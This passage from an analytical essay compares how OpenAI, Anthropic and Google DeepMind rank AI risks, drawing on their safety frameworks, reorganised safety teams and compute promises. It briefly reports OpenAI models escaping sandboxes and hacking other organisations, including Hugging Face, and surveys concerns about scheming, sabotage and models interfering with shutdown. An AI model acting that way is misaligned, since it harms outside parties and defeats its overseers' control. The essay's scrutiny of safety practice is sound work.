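Anthropic is more direct about the outcomes it fears. In *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025), its Alignment Science team says it aims to prevent catastrophes "such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control". The team expects its work to matter most in a world that AI has already transformed, so it looks for research that is possible today and useful for future systems. It compiled the list by asking its members which open problems they thought important, and it does not claim that the list is complete, so the order and number of topics are poor evidence of how the team ranks them.

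Anthropic first issued its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The early versions were similar to OpenAI's framework, setting capability levels and the safeguards that had to be ready before a model reached them. They also contained a pledge to stop if the safeguards were late. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures.

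Anthropic removed that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a developer that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. An executive put it more bluntly, telling Semafor that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also mentioned a lack of effective regulation in a statement reported by Firstpost.

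This argument has some merit. If Anthropic paused and its competitors didn't, they would soon have the most capable models, and Anthropic would have less influence over how the industry tests them. But Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and a promise to stop is mainly useful when competition puts a company that stops at a disadvantage.

The change had a smaller immediate effect than some headlines implied. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. Anthropic did turn some future requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, including RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting model weights from theft. The change therefore matters most if Anthropic has a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready, which had not yet happened.

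In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety promises from any AI company worthless. Many also expect Anthropic to keep making some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. The six-week delay to its next model in November 2026, which no pledge required, is some evidence against that prediction.

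Anthropic (2026) promised more transparency and accountability in place of the pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular Risk Reports and external review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The company revised the policy several times in the following months. Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April and version 3.4 on 8 July. The July version includes rules on how Anthropic selects external reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews contain. Outsiders may now find it easier to check Anthropic's reasoning, but they can no longer hold the company to its original rule about when to stop.

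None of this shows which failure Anthropic puts first. The pledge applied to catastrophic risks in general, so Anthropic could have dropped it whether it mainly feared bioweapons or scheming. An older provision, in the May 2025 version, is better evidence. In it, Anthropic committed to identifying and reducing the most immediate risks from "models pursuing misaligned goals" once a model could automate junior AI research work. Anthropic thus connected misalignment to AI speeding up its own development, whereas OpenAI connected it to cyberattacks.

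### Google DeepMind's four risks and its framework

Google DeepMind's researchers published the broadest of the research agendas, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in April 2025. It divides the severe risks of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across most intellectual tasks) into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment is when the AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions, and a mistake is when it causes harm without realising it. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

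The researchers concentrate on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment. A technical paper is a poor place to solve a problem caused by competition between companies or states, so this focus does not show that they consider the other two areas minor.

Google DeepMind's plan for misuse is to find dangerous capabilities early and keep them from people who would abuse them. For misalignment, it has two lines of defence. The first is to build a model with the right aims, using methods such as amplified oversight. The second is to limit the damage if that fails, by monitoring the model and restricting what it can reach. The second line suggests that the researchers take deceptive models seriously, because a developer that trusted its training methods would need it much less.

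The company's safety framework developed more slowly in this respect. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest revision, dates version 1.0 to May 2024, 2.0 to February 2025, 3.0 to September 2025 and 3.1 to 17 April 2026. The framework is built on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards.

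Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* extended the framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations" (Google DeepMind, 2025). The approach was to detect when a model becomes so good at instrumental reasoning, meaning working out which steps would serve a goal, that it could undermine human control. For instance, a model might work out that it can't finish a task if someone switches it off. But the levels for misalignment were "exploratory and intended for illustration only". Unlike most of the other levels, they did not help to define how much risk the company would accept.

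Google DeepMind also added harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, out of concern that people could misuse models to systematically change others' beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Version 3.1 keeps manipulation in the section on misuse, with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other main section covers both misalignment and AI that does machine learning research. Pairing these is sensible because a model that does much of a laboratory's research has more opportunities to sabotage it.

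### Where the three agree and differ

In the table below, a failure is *central* if a developer gives it a main category in its framework or names it as a main target of its research. It is *present* if the developer covers it in a lower tier or as part of another risk, and *absent* if the developer does not name it in the place given. The table leaves out two failure modes from the earlier list (humans being unable to check a model's work, and agents acting outside their authorised scope) because developers mostly treat oversight and containment in these documents as remedies for other failures.

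| Failure mode | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Central: two of three Tracked Categories, biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks | Central: the original pause thresholds concerned "catastrophic misuse" in particular, according to PC Gamer | Central: one of two areas of focus in 2025, and a main section of version 3.1 |
| AI speeding up its own development | Central: the third Tracked Category | Present: in the May 2025 policy, automated research triggered duties about misaligned goals | Central: named in the title of a main section of version 3.1 |
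| Loss of control | Present: a reason for tracking self-improvement, while resisting shutdown is only a Research Category | Central: "permanent loss of human control" is a named concern of the research agenda | Present: version 3.0 covers models that interfere with shutdown |
| Scheming | Present: deception and sabotage fall under the Research Category Undermining Safeguards | Present: "models pursuing misaligned goals" in the May 2025 policy | Present: version 3.0 looks for reasoning that could undermine human control |
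| Reward hacking | Absent from the Preparedness Framework's categories, but central to the September 2026 training guidelines | Absent from the research agenda's statement of purpose | Present: part of the misalignment that "robust training" should prevent |
| Harmful manipulation | Absent from the Preparedness Framework since April 2025 | Absent from the research agenda's statement of purpose | Present: a type of misuse since version 3.0 |

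All three developers give misuse a prominent place and take AI research by AI seriously. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also put misalignment near the top of their research agendas, but all three have firmer rules for misuse than for scheming. The most likely explanation is that scheming is much harder to test for.

The agendas differ on narrower points. OpenAI has written the most about reward hacking and containment, perhaps because it had the most conspicuous failures to respond to. Google DeepMind kept manipulation in its framework after OpenAI decided that persuasion did not belong in such a framework. Anthropic gave up its rule about pausing, while OpenAI kept a rule to halt development at the Critical risk level until it has specified safeguards. But OpenAI has its own exception for competition. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards,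 OpenAI may relax its safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than its competitor.

### How much a statement is worth

Listing a risk takes a developer almost no effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company whose top priority was bioweapons risk would include it in its framework with probability 1, and a company with a different top priority would include it with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio is about 1.05, so the inclusion of bioweapons in all three frameworks is very weak evidence that any of the companies puts that risk first.

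A document's audience can also determine which risks it lists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for loss of control and harmful manipulation, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published the governance framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The two extra tiers are probably better evidence of what regulators want to read about than of a change in OpenAI's priorities.

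Research agendas have a different audience. Anthropic addresses its recommendations to researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks but don't know what to work on, some of whom it might like to hire. A company that wants to attract such people has a reason to emphasise problems they find interesting, such as deceptive models, over dull ones, such as access controls. But recruiting people to work on those problems and then giving them other work would be awkward, so the incentive does not make the agenda false.

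Still, statements are more specific than most conduct about which failures a developer is concerned with. For example, OpenAI's framework distinguishes a model that underperforms on tests from one that sabotages its safeguards, a difference that headcounts could not show.

Revisions to a list of risks are usually more informative than the list, because a developer has to decide to make them. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own five months later, when both faced much the same technology. A developer that copied the industry's standard list would have made neither change. The contrast is good evidence that the two companies judged this risk differently, though OpenAI may just have required a risk to be more severe before listing it.

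Outsiders can also check a specific statement later, as they did with Anthropic's pledge. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is unusually precise for such a document. A model can reach it by producing a full generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Release dates give only a rough idea of OpenAI's speed, since the company can hold a finished model back. Outsiders would need its internal development records to apply the test properly.

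## Safety teams that OpenAI opened, merged and closed

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff at least six times between May 2024 and July 2026. It closed three teams, moved decisions about risk to a committee, and later put its safety teams under a research executive. The sixth change involved Preparedness, which assesses whether models could cause a catastrophe. The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether the company closed that team.

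Reorganising teams disrupts a company more than adding a line to a framework does, because people have to change jobs. It is also harder to interpret. A closed team may have worked on five failure modes or on none in particular, so working out what its closure meant requires tracing where its people and projects went.

### Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024

Superalignment lasted about ten months of its planned four years. It studied problems that were far removed from the products OpenAI was selling, such as how humans could check work beyond their understanding.

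The team's two leaders resigned within days of each other. Leike publicly criticised OpenAI, while Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, said he was confident that its AGI would be "both safe and beneficial", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). Leike's statement is the better evidence, because criticism, unlike praise, could lose a departing employee a lot of money. OpenAI at that time required departing employees to sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, a publication on AI and capitalism.

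OpenAI said it was integrating the group into its wider research. Altman and Brockman also answered Leike in a joint post, in which they prioritized testing current models over theory about future ones. This is a reasonable view of how to do the research, because nobody can run experiments on a superintelligence, and a team devoted to one might spend four years on methods that turn out not to work. The rival explanation is that OpenAI wanted the resources for products, which fits reports that the team never got its promised compute.

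If Altman and Brockman's view was the real reason, we would expect OpenAI to have put more effort into testing current models afterwards. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI's spokesperson responded, in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that such descriptions weren't very fair. The report is some evidence against OpenAI's explanation, but it isn't decisive, because automated tests might do as much in less time.

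The alignment research continued in some form. John Schulman, the co-founder who led alignment after Leike, left for Anthropic in August 2024, so the work lost a second leader within three months. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, later discussed this research during the court case between Elon Musk and Altman. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, he said other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness. He described the current alignment team as helping to train models in ways that "align with human values". This sounds closer to improving today's models than to Superalignment's original problem, although a one-line description in court may leave out a lot.

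### AGI Readiness, closed in October 2024

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company's executives and board on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. Miles Brundage, who led the team, defined readiness as roughly the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and beneficially. The team therefore worked on preparation in general rather than on any one failure mode.

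When Brundage resigned in October 2024, he announced that the team was closing. The team's economists had recently become a separate group, which OpenAI put under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The remaining members went to other teams. Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was building. One of Brundage's close colleagues, who had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities and on governing agentic systems, left the company instead.

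The simplest explanation is that the team depended on one senior adviser, Brundage, and OpenAI saw no need to replace him. The Obsolete Newsletter raised the possibility that OpenAI's leaders had stopped listening to him. Brundage said he had already told them a fair amount about the gaps he saw, and that he wanted more freedom to publish.

Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. By his account, the company closed its readiness team while its leaders accepted that it wasn't ready. But a company can be unready today and still be on course to be ready in time. Brundage made this distinction himself, though he thought the remaining gaps were substantial.

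### Mission Alignment, September 2024 to early 2026

Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead Mission Alignment. OpenAI broke up the team about sixteen months later and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

The Mission Alignment team's name is confusing. In AI research, alignment usually means getting a model to do what its developers intend, but Platformer describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) instead quotes OpenAI's description of work to make its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds more technical.

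Brundage's farewell message makes Mission Alignment look more like a successor to AGI Readiness than to Superalignment, because he handed it projects from AGI Readiness. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* suggests that it succeeded Superalignment, but a team of seven would have been an odd replacement for one that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its compute. Mission Alignment's closure is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI gave up on scheming or scalable oversight for a second time.

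OpenAI confirmed that the team's members had taken other roles. Achiam became chief futurist, then left the company in July 2026. If he had taken over part of Brundage's work, the closures of AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment are evidence about one broad priority rather than two separate ones. In that case, OpenAI twice failed to keep a permanent team working on how the company should prepare for what it was building.

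### Safety moves under research, July 2026

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who already led alignment and became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. This reorganisation affected far more of OpenAI's safety work than the closure of a seven-person team did. Heidecke's work had included model alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

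In a memo quoted in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them after much shorter cycles, and that this made safety work harder to coordinate. In a separate statement, he said safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

This is a good reason for integration. If a new model comes out every few weeks, a separate team that first sees it near the end of development has little time to change anything. But a company in a hurry also has a reason to weaken a team that slows it down. Gizmodo considers both readings and notes that there is no direct evidence for the second. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that same week, while acknowledging that it showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. The release shows that shorter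 cycles and worse behaviour were arriving together. The problem Chen described was therefore real, but this doesn't show that his solution was the right one.

Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Either the company had separated safety from research in between, or the first attempt hadn't gone far enough. Both possibilities suggest that managers were still looking for an arrangement that worked, which makes it harder to infer OpenAI's considered priorities from any single arrangement.

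The change was also disruptive. By mid-August the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization", according to a Wired report summarised in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The merger came at a bad time, because around then OpenAI was also dealing with the discovery that those models had escaped their sandboxes and hacked other organisations. Even a sensible merger can distract researchers for a few months.

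### Preparedness and the dispute over its closure

Obsolete dates the Preparedness team to December 2023. The team's job was to track and reduce catastrophic risks from OpenAI's most capable models, starting with cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It therefore worked mainly on misuse, though its work on model autonomy also covered loss of control.

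The team changed leaders often. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, then stepped down in spring 2025 to write code again as a self-described intern on a healthcare team. Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic, took over in February 2026 and led the team for about five months.

When Candela stepped down, OpenAI said several teams now shared the preparedness work. It had also moved all governance of these risks to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. So OpenAI had dispersed at least part of Preparedness more than a year before the newspapers reported its end.

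In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. According to The Next Web's article on that report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI had made senior staff in existing teams responsible for separate subjects, including biological risk and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and Scandinaro stayed to study the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

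OpenAI told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain, now described as head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) shows that OpenAI gave the same statement to another outlet. The Next Web conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. As of 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

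Both sides say that OpenAI divided the work by subject and gave each subject to a senior person. They disagree about whether several subject leaders with the same boss are still a team. Preparedness was Scandinaro's main job. In the structure OpenAI described, Jain is responsible for all three subjects and also runs the rest of the company's safety systems. OpenAI seems to have kept the work but removed a layer of management devoted to it, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to call that a closure.

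The three subjects in OpenAI's denial match the three Tracked Categories in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not name a leader for the framework's lower tier, the Research Categories, which include deception and sabotage. The structure therefore follows the framework's ranking, but the lack of a named leader is only weak evidence of neglect, because Glaese's alignment staff may well work on those categories.

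OpenAI closed its Preparedness team at the end of July, soon after the disclosure that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Several reports stress the timing, and Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* puts the two events only days apart. But Chen had announced the merger of safety and research in early July, before the disclosure. Preparedness evaluations were already part of Heidecke's work, and Jain took over from him. The closure therefore looks like the second stage of the same reorganisation, so treating it and the merger as separate signals would probably count one decision twice.

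### The arguments for and against dispersal

Brockman defended the changes to Preparedness by saying that more capable models needed "more robust" safeguards and that OpenAI wanted to integrate research, safety, security and model development more closely. The Next Web makes a similar case, arguing that colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, and that the team's members may know less about a model than the engineers who built it. A biologist who works beside those engineers can see a problem during training and ask for a change that week.

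The Hugging Face attack gives some support to this view because it shows a gap between analysis and engineering. OpenAI had a Preparedness team and had described this danger in advance, yet the people running the test left the model unmonitored. Closer integration might have helped, but so might a central team with the power to require monitoring.

The main objection to dispersal is that no single team assesses all the risks together, and many dangerous situations involve several abilities at once. For example, a model that is good at hacking could disable the monitoring that the self-improvement team relies on. The cybersecurity leader might judge that outsiders can't misuse the model, and the self-improvement leader might judge that it can't yet do research alone. Both could be right and still miss the risk from the combined abilities. Jain could notice it, but only if she has time to look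 for it.

This problem predates July 2026. In 2025, a former employee told Obsolete that details about safety procedures were "very siloed" and said, "I could never really tell what we had promised." OpenAI already had a team devoted to catastrophic risk in those years, so having one evidently didn't guarantee that anyone inside had a full view of the company's safety procedures and promises.

A second objection is that dispersed staff may be unable to refuse a launch. The Next Web argues that a named team used to decide whether a model had reached a critical threshold, and that senior people inside the teams shipping the product now decide. They may find it hard to say a model is too dangerous when their manager wants it finished within days.

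The Next Web probably overstates how much power Preparedness had. In April 2025 OpenAI's spokesperson said that Agarwal, as chair of the Safety Advisory Group, was deciding which safeguards were necessary. The board's Safety and Security Committee also makes recommendations on critical decisions. Both bodies still existed in October 2026, when three fired safety researchers addressed an open letter to them, as reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Dispersing Preparedness left both bodies in place, though it may have reduced the quality of the information they receive.

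Still, committees depend on their members. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024 with directors and five staff members, and by April 2025 only two of those five still had similar jobs at the company. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, the month of the merger. The chair of her committee rotates every year, so she may no longer have held the post, but OpenAI lost someone who had spent years learning how these decisions worked.

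After the dispersal, OpenAI held back its next model in early August because of the model's cyber capabilities, and stopped training for 11 days in September. Whoever made those decisions, the company could still stop. But the decisions followed a public embarrassment, when OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be careful. A refusal to proceed when there was no outside scrutiny would be a better test.

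No outlet appears to have reported the closure of another safety team by December 2026. The changes reported later in the autumn involved individuals and outside assessors. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* reported that Robinson, who worked on safety transparency and helped produce system cards, left OpenAI in October.

The four outside organisations that OpenAI signed up as assessors in November could provide the independent overview that a dispersed organisation lacks, but their access is limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes, only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, according to an NPR report republished by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for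 this kind of assessment and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. For now, assessors may therefore need OpenAI's permission to find out how its biology and cybersecurity leaders resolve a disagreement.

### How reliable the closures are as evidence

OpenAI also closes teams that don't work on safety. It wound down its robotics work in 2020, rebuilt it in 2024 and dispersed it in November 2026, as Ryan describes. Robotics research went to Chen, and the applied and hardware work went to Brockman's organisation. OpenAI said that dispersing the team would speed up the work, as it had said about safety.

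| Team | Subject | Lifespan | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Control and oversight of AI much smarter than people | About 10 months | Wider research |
| AGI Readiness | Preparing OpenAI and the world for AGI | Closed October 2024 | Partly to Mission Alignment, the rest to various teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission | About 16 months | Various teams |
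| Preparedness | Misuse, and AI autonomy and self-improvement | About two and a half years, if it has closed | Subject leaders under the head of safety |
| Robotics | Not a safety team | Two to three years | Research under Chen, applied work under Brockman |

OpenAI changes so much that closing a safety team doesn't necessarily mean that its subject has become less important to the company. Its robotics team lasted longer than Superalignment or Mission Alignment, but not very long. OpenAI has also scaled back Sora, its video generator, and it lost its chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer in the same summer as its heads of safety and ethics.

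The more often OpenAI closes teams through ordinary reorganisation, the less a closure shows that it didn't value a safety team. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that every specialist team has the same chance of being closed this way within two years, and that a safety team OpenAI doesn't value faces a further, independent 30 per cent chance of closure. If the ordinary chance is 5 per cent, an unvalued team has a 33.5 per cent chance of closing, which is 6.7 times that of a valued team. If the ordinary chance is 40 per cent, an unvalued team has a 58 per cent chance of closing, which is only 1.45 times that of a valued team. OpenAI's history looks more like the second case, but these few teams are a poor sample for estimating the true rate, because newspapers report closures and seldom report that a team has survived another year.

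The end of Superalignment is stronger evidence of a lower priority than the end of the robotics team, even though the two announcements sounded alike. Outsiders can test OpenAI's claim that its general-purpose models can handle robotics. In an Nvidia simulation study, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for the leading specialised models. There is no similar test of whether dispersed safety staff are better at preventing a catastrophe. OpenAI also kept a concrete goal for robotics, since Altman reportedly wants to show a humanoid robot in public in 2027. When it closed Superalignment, it replaced a four-year deadline with a general promise of integration.

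The closures don't consistently point to one failure mode as OpenAI's priority. Superalignment was the only closed team devoted to misalignment, and Preparedness, which OpenAI may or may not have closed, dealt mostly with misuse. Taken alone, the closure of Superalignment would suggest that OpenAI cared less about losing control of its models, whereas a closure of Preparedness might suggest that it cared less about bioweapons.

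OpenAI has been more willing to break up teams working on distant or company-wide questions than to stop work tied to its next model. It disbanded Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, which dealt with questions it did not have to answer to launch any particular model. Preparedness tests are part of releasing a model, and the subjects they cover still have named leaders. This pattern fits Altman and Brockman's preference for testing current models, as well as ordinary commercial pressure.

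There are exceptions. Scandinaro now works on self-improving AI, much of which lies in the future. In October 2026, OpenAI's research leaders said that monitorability (how well overseers can tell what a model is doing and why) had long been a core part of their research, and pointed to published studies and openly released tests. That work could help catch a scheming model, and OpenAI was still doing it more than two years after it closed Superalignment.

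## Compute promises, headcounts and publication counts

A promised share of compute or a count of researchers depends on what someone chose to count and what they divided it by, and those choices can affect the result as much as the developer's priorities do. Such figures are easier to compare across years and companies than reorganisations are, which can make them look like firmer evidence of those priorities.

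### OpenAI's promise of compute

When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. The promise was unusually specific because it tied a quantity to a single problem. Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI*, 2023).

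The research plan depended on that compute. OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good as a person at alignment research, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work. A team short of chips could still write papers but couldn't carry out the plan.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Kahn's six sources said that the Superalignment team's compute came out of OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that it never came close to 20 per cent. Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects between budget meetings, but the team's requests were routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was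 among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

Five of the six sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, and the sources said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to get it compute. The sixth source said the shortage had been there from the start.

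If the five are right, the team may have lost its compute mainly because it lost its sponsor, which would be little evidence of how much OpenAI feared superintelligence. If the sixth is right, OpenAI was already withholding the compute while it was still advertising the promise to recruits. Both accounts can be partly true, since a shortage can exist from the start and then get worse. In either case, executives kept giving the chips to other work, so the shortage is good evidence of how OpenAI allocated its compute, even if it is weak evidence of how concerned the company was.

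OpenAI had one possible defence, though not a very convincing one. It had promised the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and had said it expected many teams to contribute. Kahn's sources knew what Superalignment received, but other groups may have used compute on the same problem. However, Leike had said that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined Superalignment, and it is hard to see who else would have used a large share.

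### What the promise could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. The team didn't know whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or perhaps 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. According to a summary in the business newsletter Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only around 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. If the bulk was due in the fourth year, OpenAI was on schedule when it closed the team. OpenAI would presumably have told the team if that was the plan, but the wording of the promise doesn't rule it out.

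Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it could also have become a small share of the company's compute, because the supply was growing so fast. As an illustration, let *C* be a year's worth of OpenAI's compute in 2023, and suppose that the supply triples every year. Over four years the company has *C* + 3*C* + 9*C* + 27*C* = 40*C*. The table compares a promise of 0.2*C* in total, spread evenly over the four years, with a promise of 0.2*C* every year.

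| Year | OpenAI's total compute | Share if the problem gets 0.05*C* a year | Share if the problem gets 0.2*C* a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *C* | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 3*C* | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 9*C* | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 27*C* | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| All four | 40*C* | 0.5% | 2% |

Tripling is a realistic assumption. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), puts the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 2 per cent of the 2025 figure. Gigawatts understate the growth in computing power, because newer chips do more work with the same electrical power. Allowing for this, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year. At that rate the four-year total is 85*C*, and the two shares fall to about 0.24 and 0.94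 per cent.

"Secured" is ambiguous as well. Friar writes that getting the best compute takes commitments made years in advance, so a company may have secured chips that nobody has built yet. If OpenAI already had contracts in July 2023 for half of the 40*C*, a fifth of that would be 4*C*, or 10 per cent of everything it used over the four years. If the contracts covered all 40*C*, the share would be 20 per cent. OpenAI's wording therefore fits any share from 0.5 to 20 per cent, a fortyfold range.

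Delivering the promised compute would have been a costly signal. Friar says that revenue tracked compute closely, and her figures work out to roughly $10 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt in each of the three years. At that ratio, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity corresponded to about $400 million in annual revenue. The ratio is an average, and additional chips might have earned much more or much less, but Friar believes that more compute would have brought in customers faster. Announcing the promise cost OpenAI very little by comparison. The announcement also helped with hiring, since it invited machine learning researchers to apply.

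OpenAI's training monitor, by contrast, uses more compute as training runs grow. If OpenAI had promised alignment research a share of next year's compute, the amount for that research would also have grown with the company's total. Outsiders could have checked the promise if OpenAI had published both its total compute and the amount used for alignment research.

### Who counts as safety staff

About 25 people were still on the Superalignment team when OpenAI closed it in May 2024, according to Kahn. Much of the team had come from OpenAI's earlier alignment group, and OpenAI reassigned those who remained at the end, so the company neither gained 25 safety researchers by creating the team nor lost 25 by closing it.

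The most recent total for OpenAI, from an article on Kolter's court testimony, is about 200 people working on safety. That is eight times Superalignment's 25, but it covers safety in general, which can include people who build filters against misuse or test models before launch, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's effort grew eightfold. The total also wouldn't change if OpenAI moved fifty people from research on deceptive models to bioweapons risks. A company could also raise its safety headcount a lot by including people on loosely related projects. Altman told the New Yorker, in remarks that Tech Brew relayed, that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

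In 2024, a Google DeepMind researcher said that any number from 30 to 50 was a defensible count of the people working there on AGI alignment and frontier safety, depending on where one drew the boundaries. Even 50 left out colleagues who worked on the safety of current products or on adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to trick them). Comparing 30 to 50 people at Google DeepMind with 200 at OpenAI would therefore show almost nothing about which company cares more about safety.

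Growth rates depend less on how a team is defined than headcounts do, as long as the definition stays the same. The Google DeepMind team grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent in the first part of 2024. Together, these increases made the team about 1.9 times its original size, which was somewhere between 16 and 26 people. The researcher who gave the figures used an arbitrary definition of the team, but expected other definitions to give similar growth.

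The newest figure for Anthropic is from November 2026, when it was moving more than 100 employees, about 2 per cent of its staff, to safety work. The figure doesn't show how many people work on safety in total. The move would double a safety staff of 100 but add only about a ninth to one of 900. The announcement is still informative because reassigning people takes them away from other work, whereas a fast-growing company can hire safety researchers without cutting back on anything else.

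Company size also matters when interpreting a safety team's headcount. If a team doubles from 25 to 50 people while its company grows from 1,000 to 4,000, the team's share of the staff halves from 2.5 to 1.25 per cent. OpenAI's 200 safety staff would be 4 per cent of a company with 5,000 employees and 2 per cent of one with 10,000. For Google DeepMind, it's unclear whether to compare the safety team with DeepMind's staff or with all of Google's, because the team also led the work on a safety framework that applies across Google.

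Headcounts also don't show how much compute a team has. Kahn reports that Superalignment published experiments in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute. An outsider who knew only that OpenAI had about two dozen researchers on the problem would have overestimated the priority it was getting. The error is likely to be bigger for alignment research on large models than for work such as writing safety policies, which needs far less compute.

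### What the three companies publish

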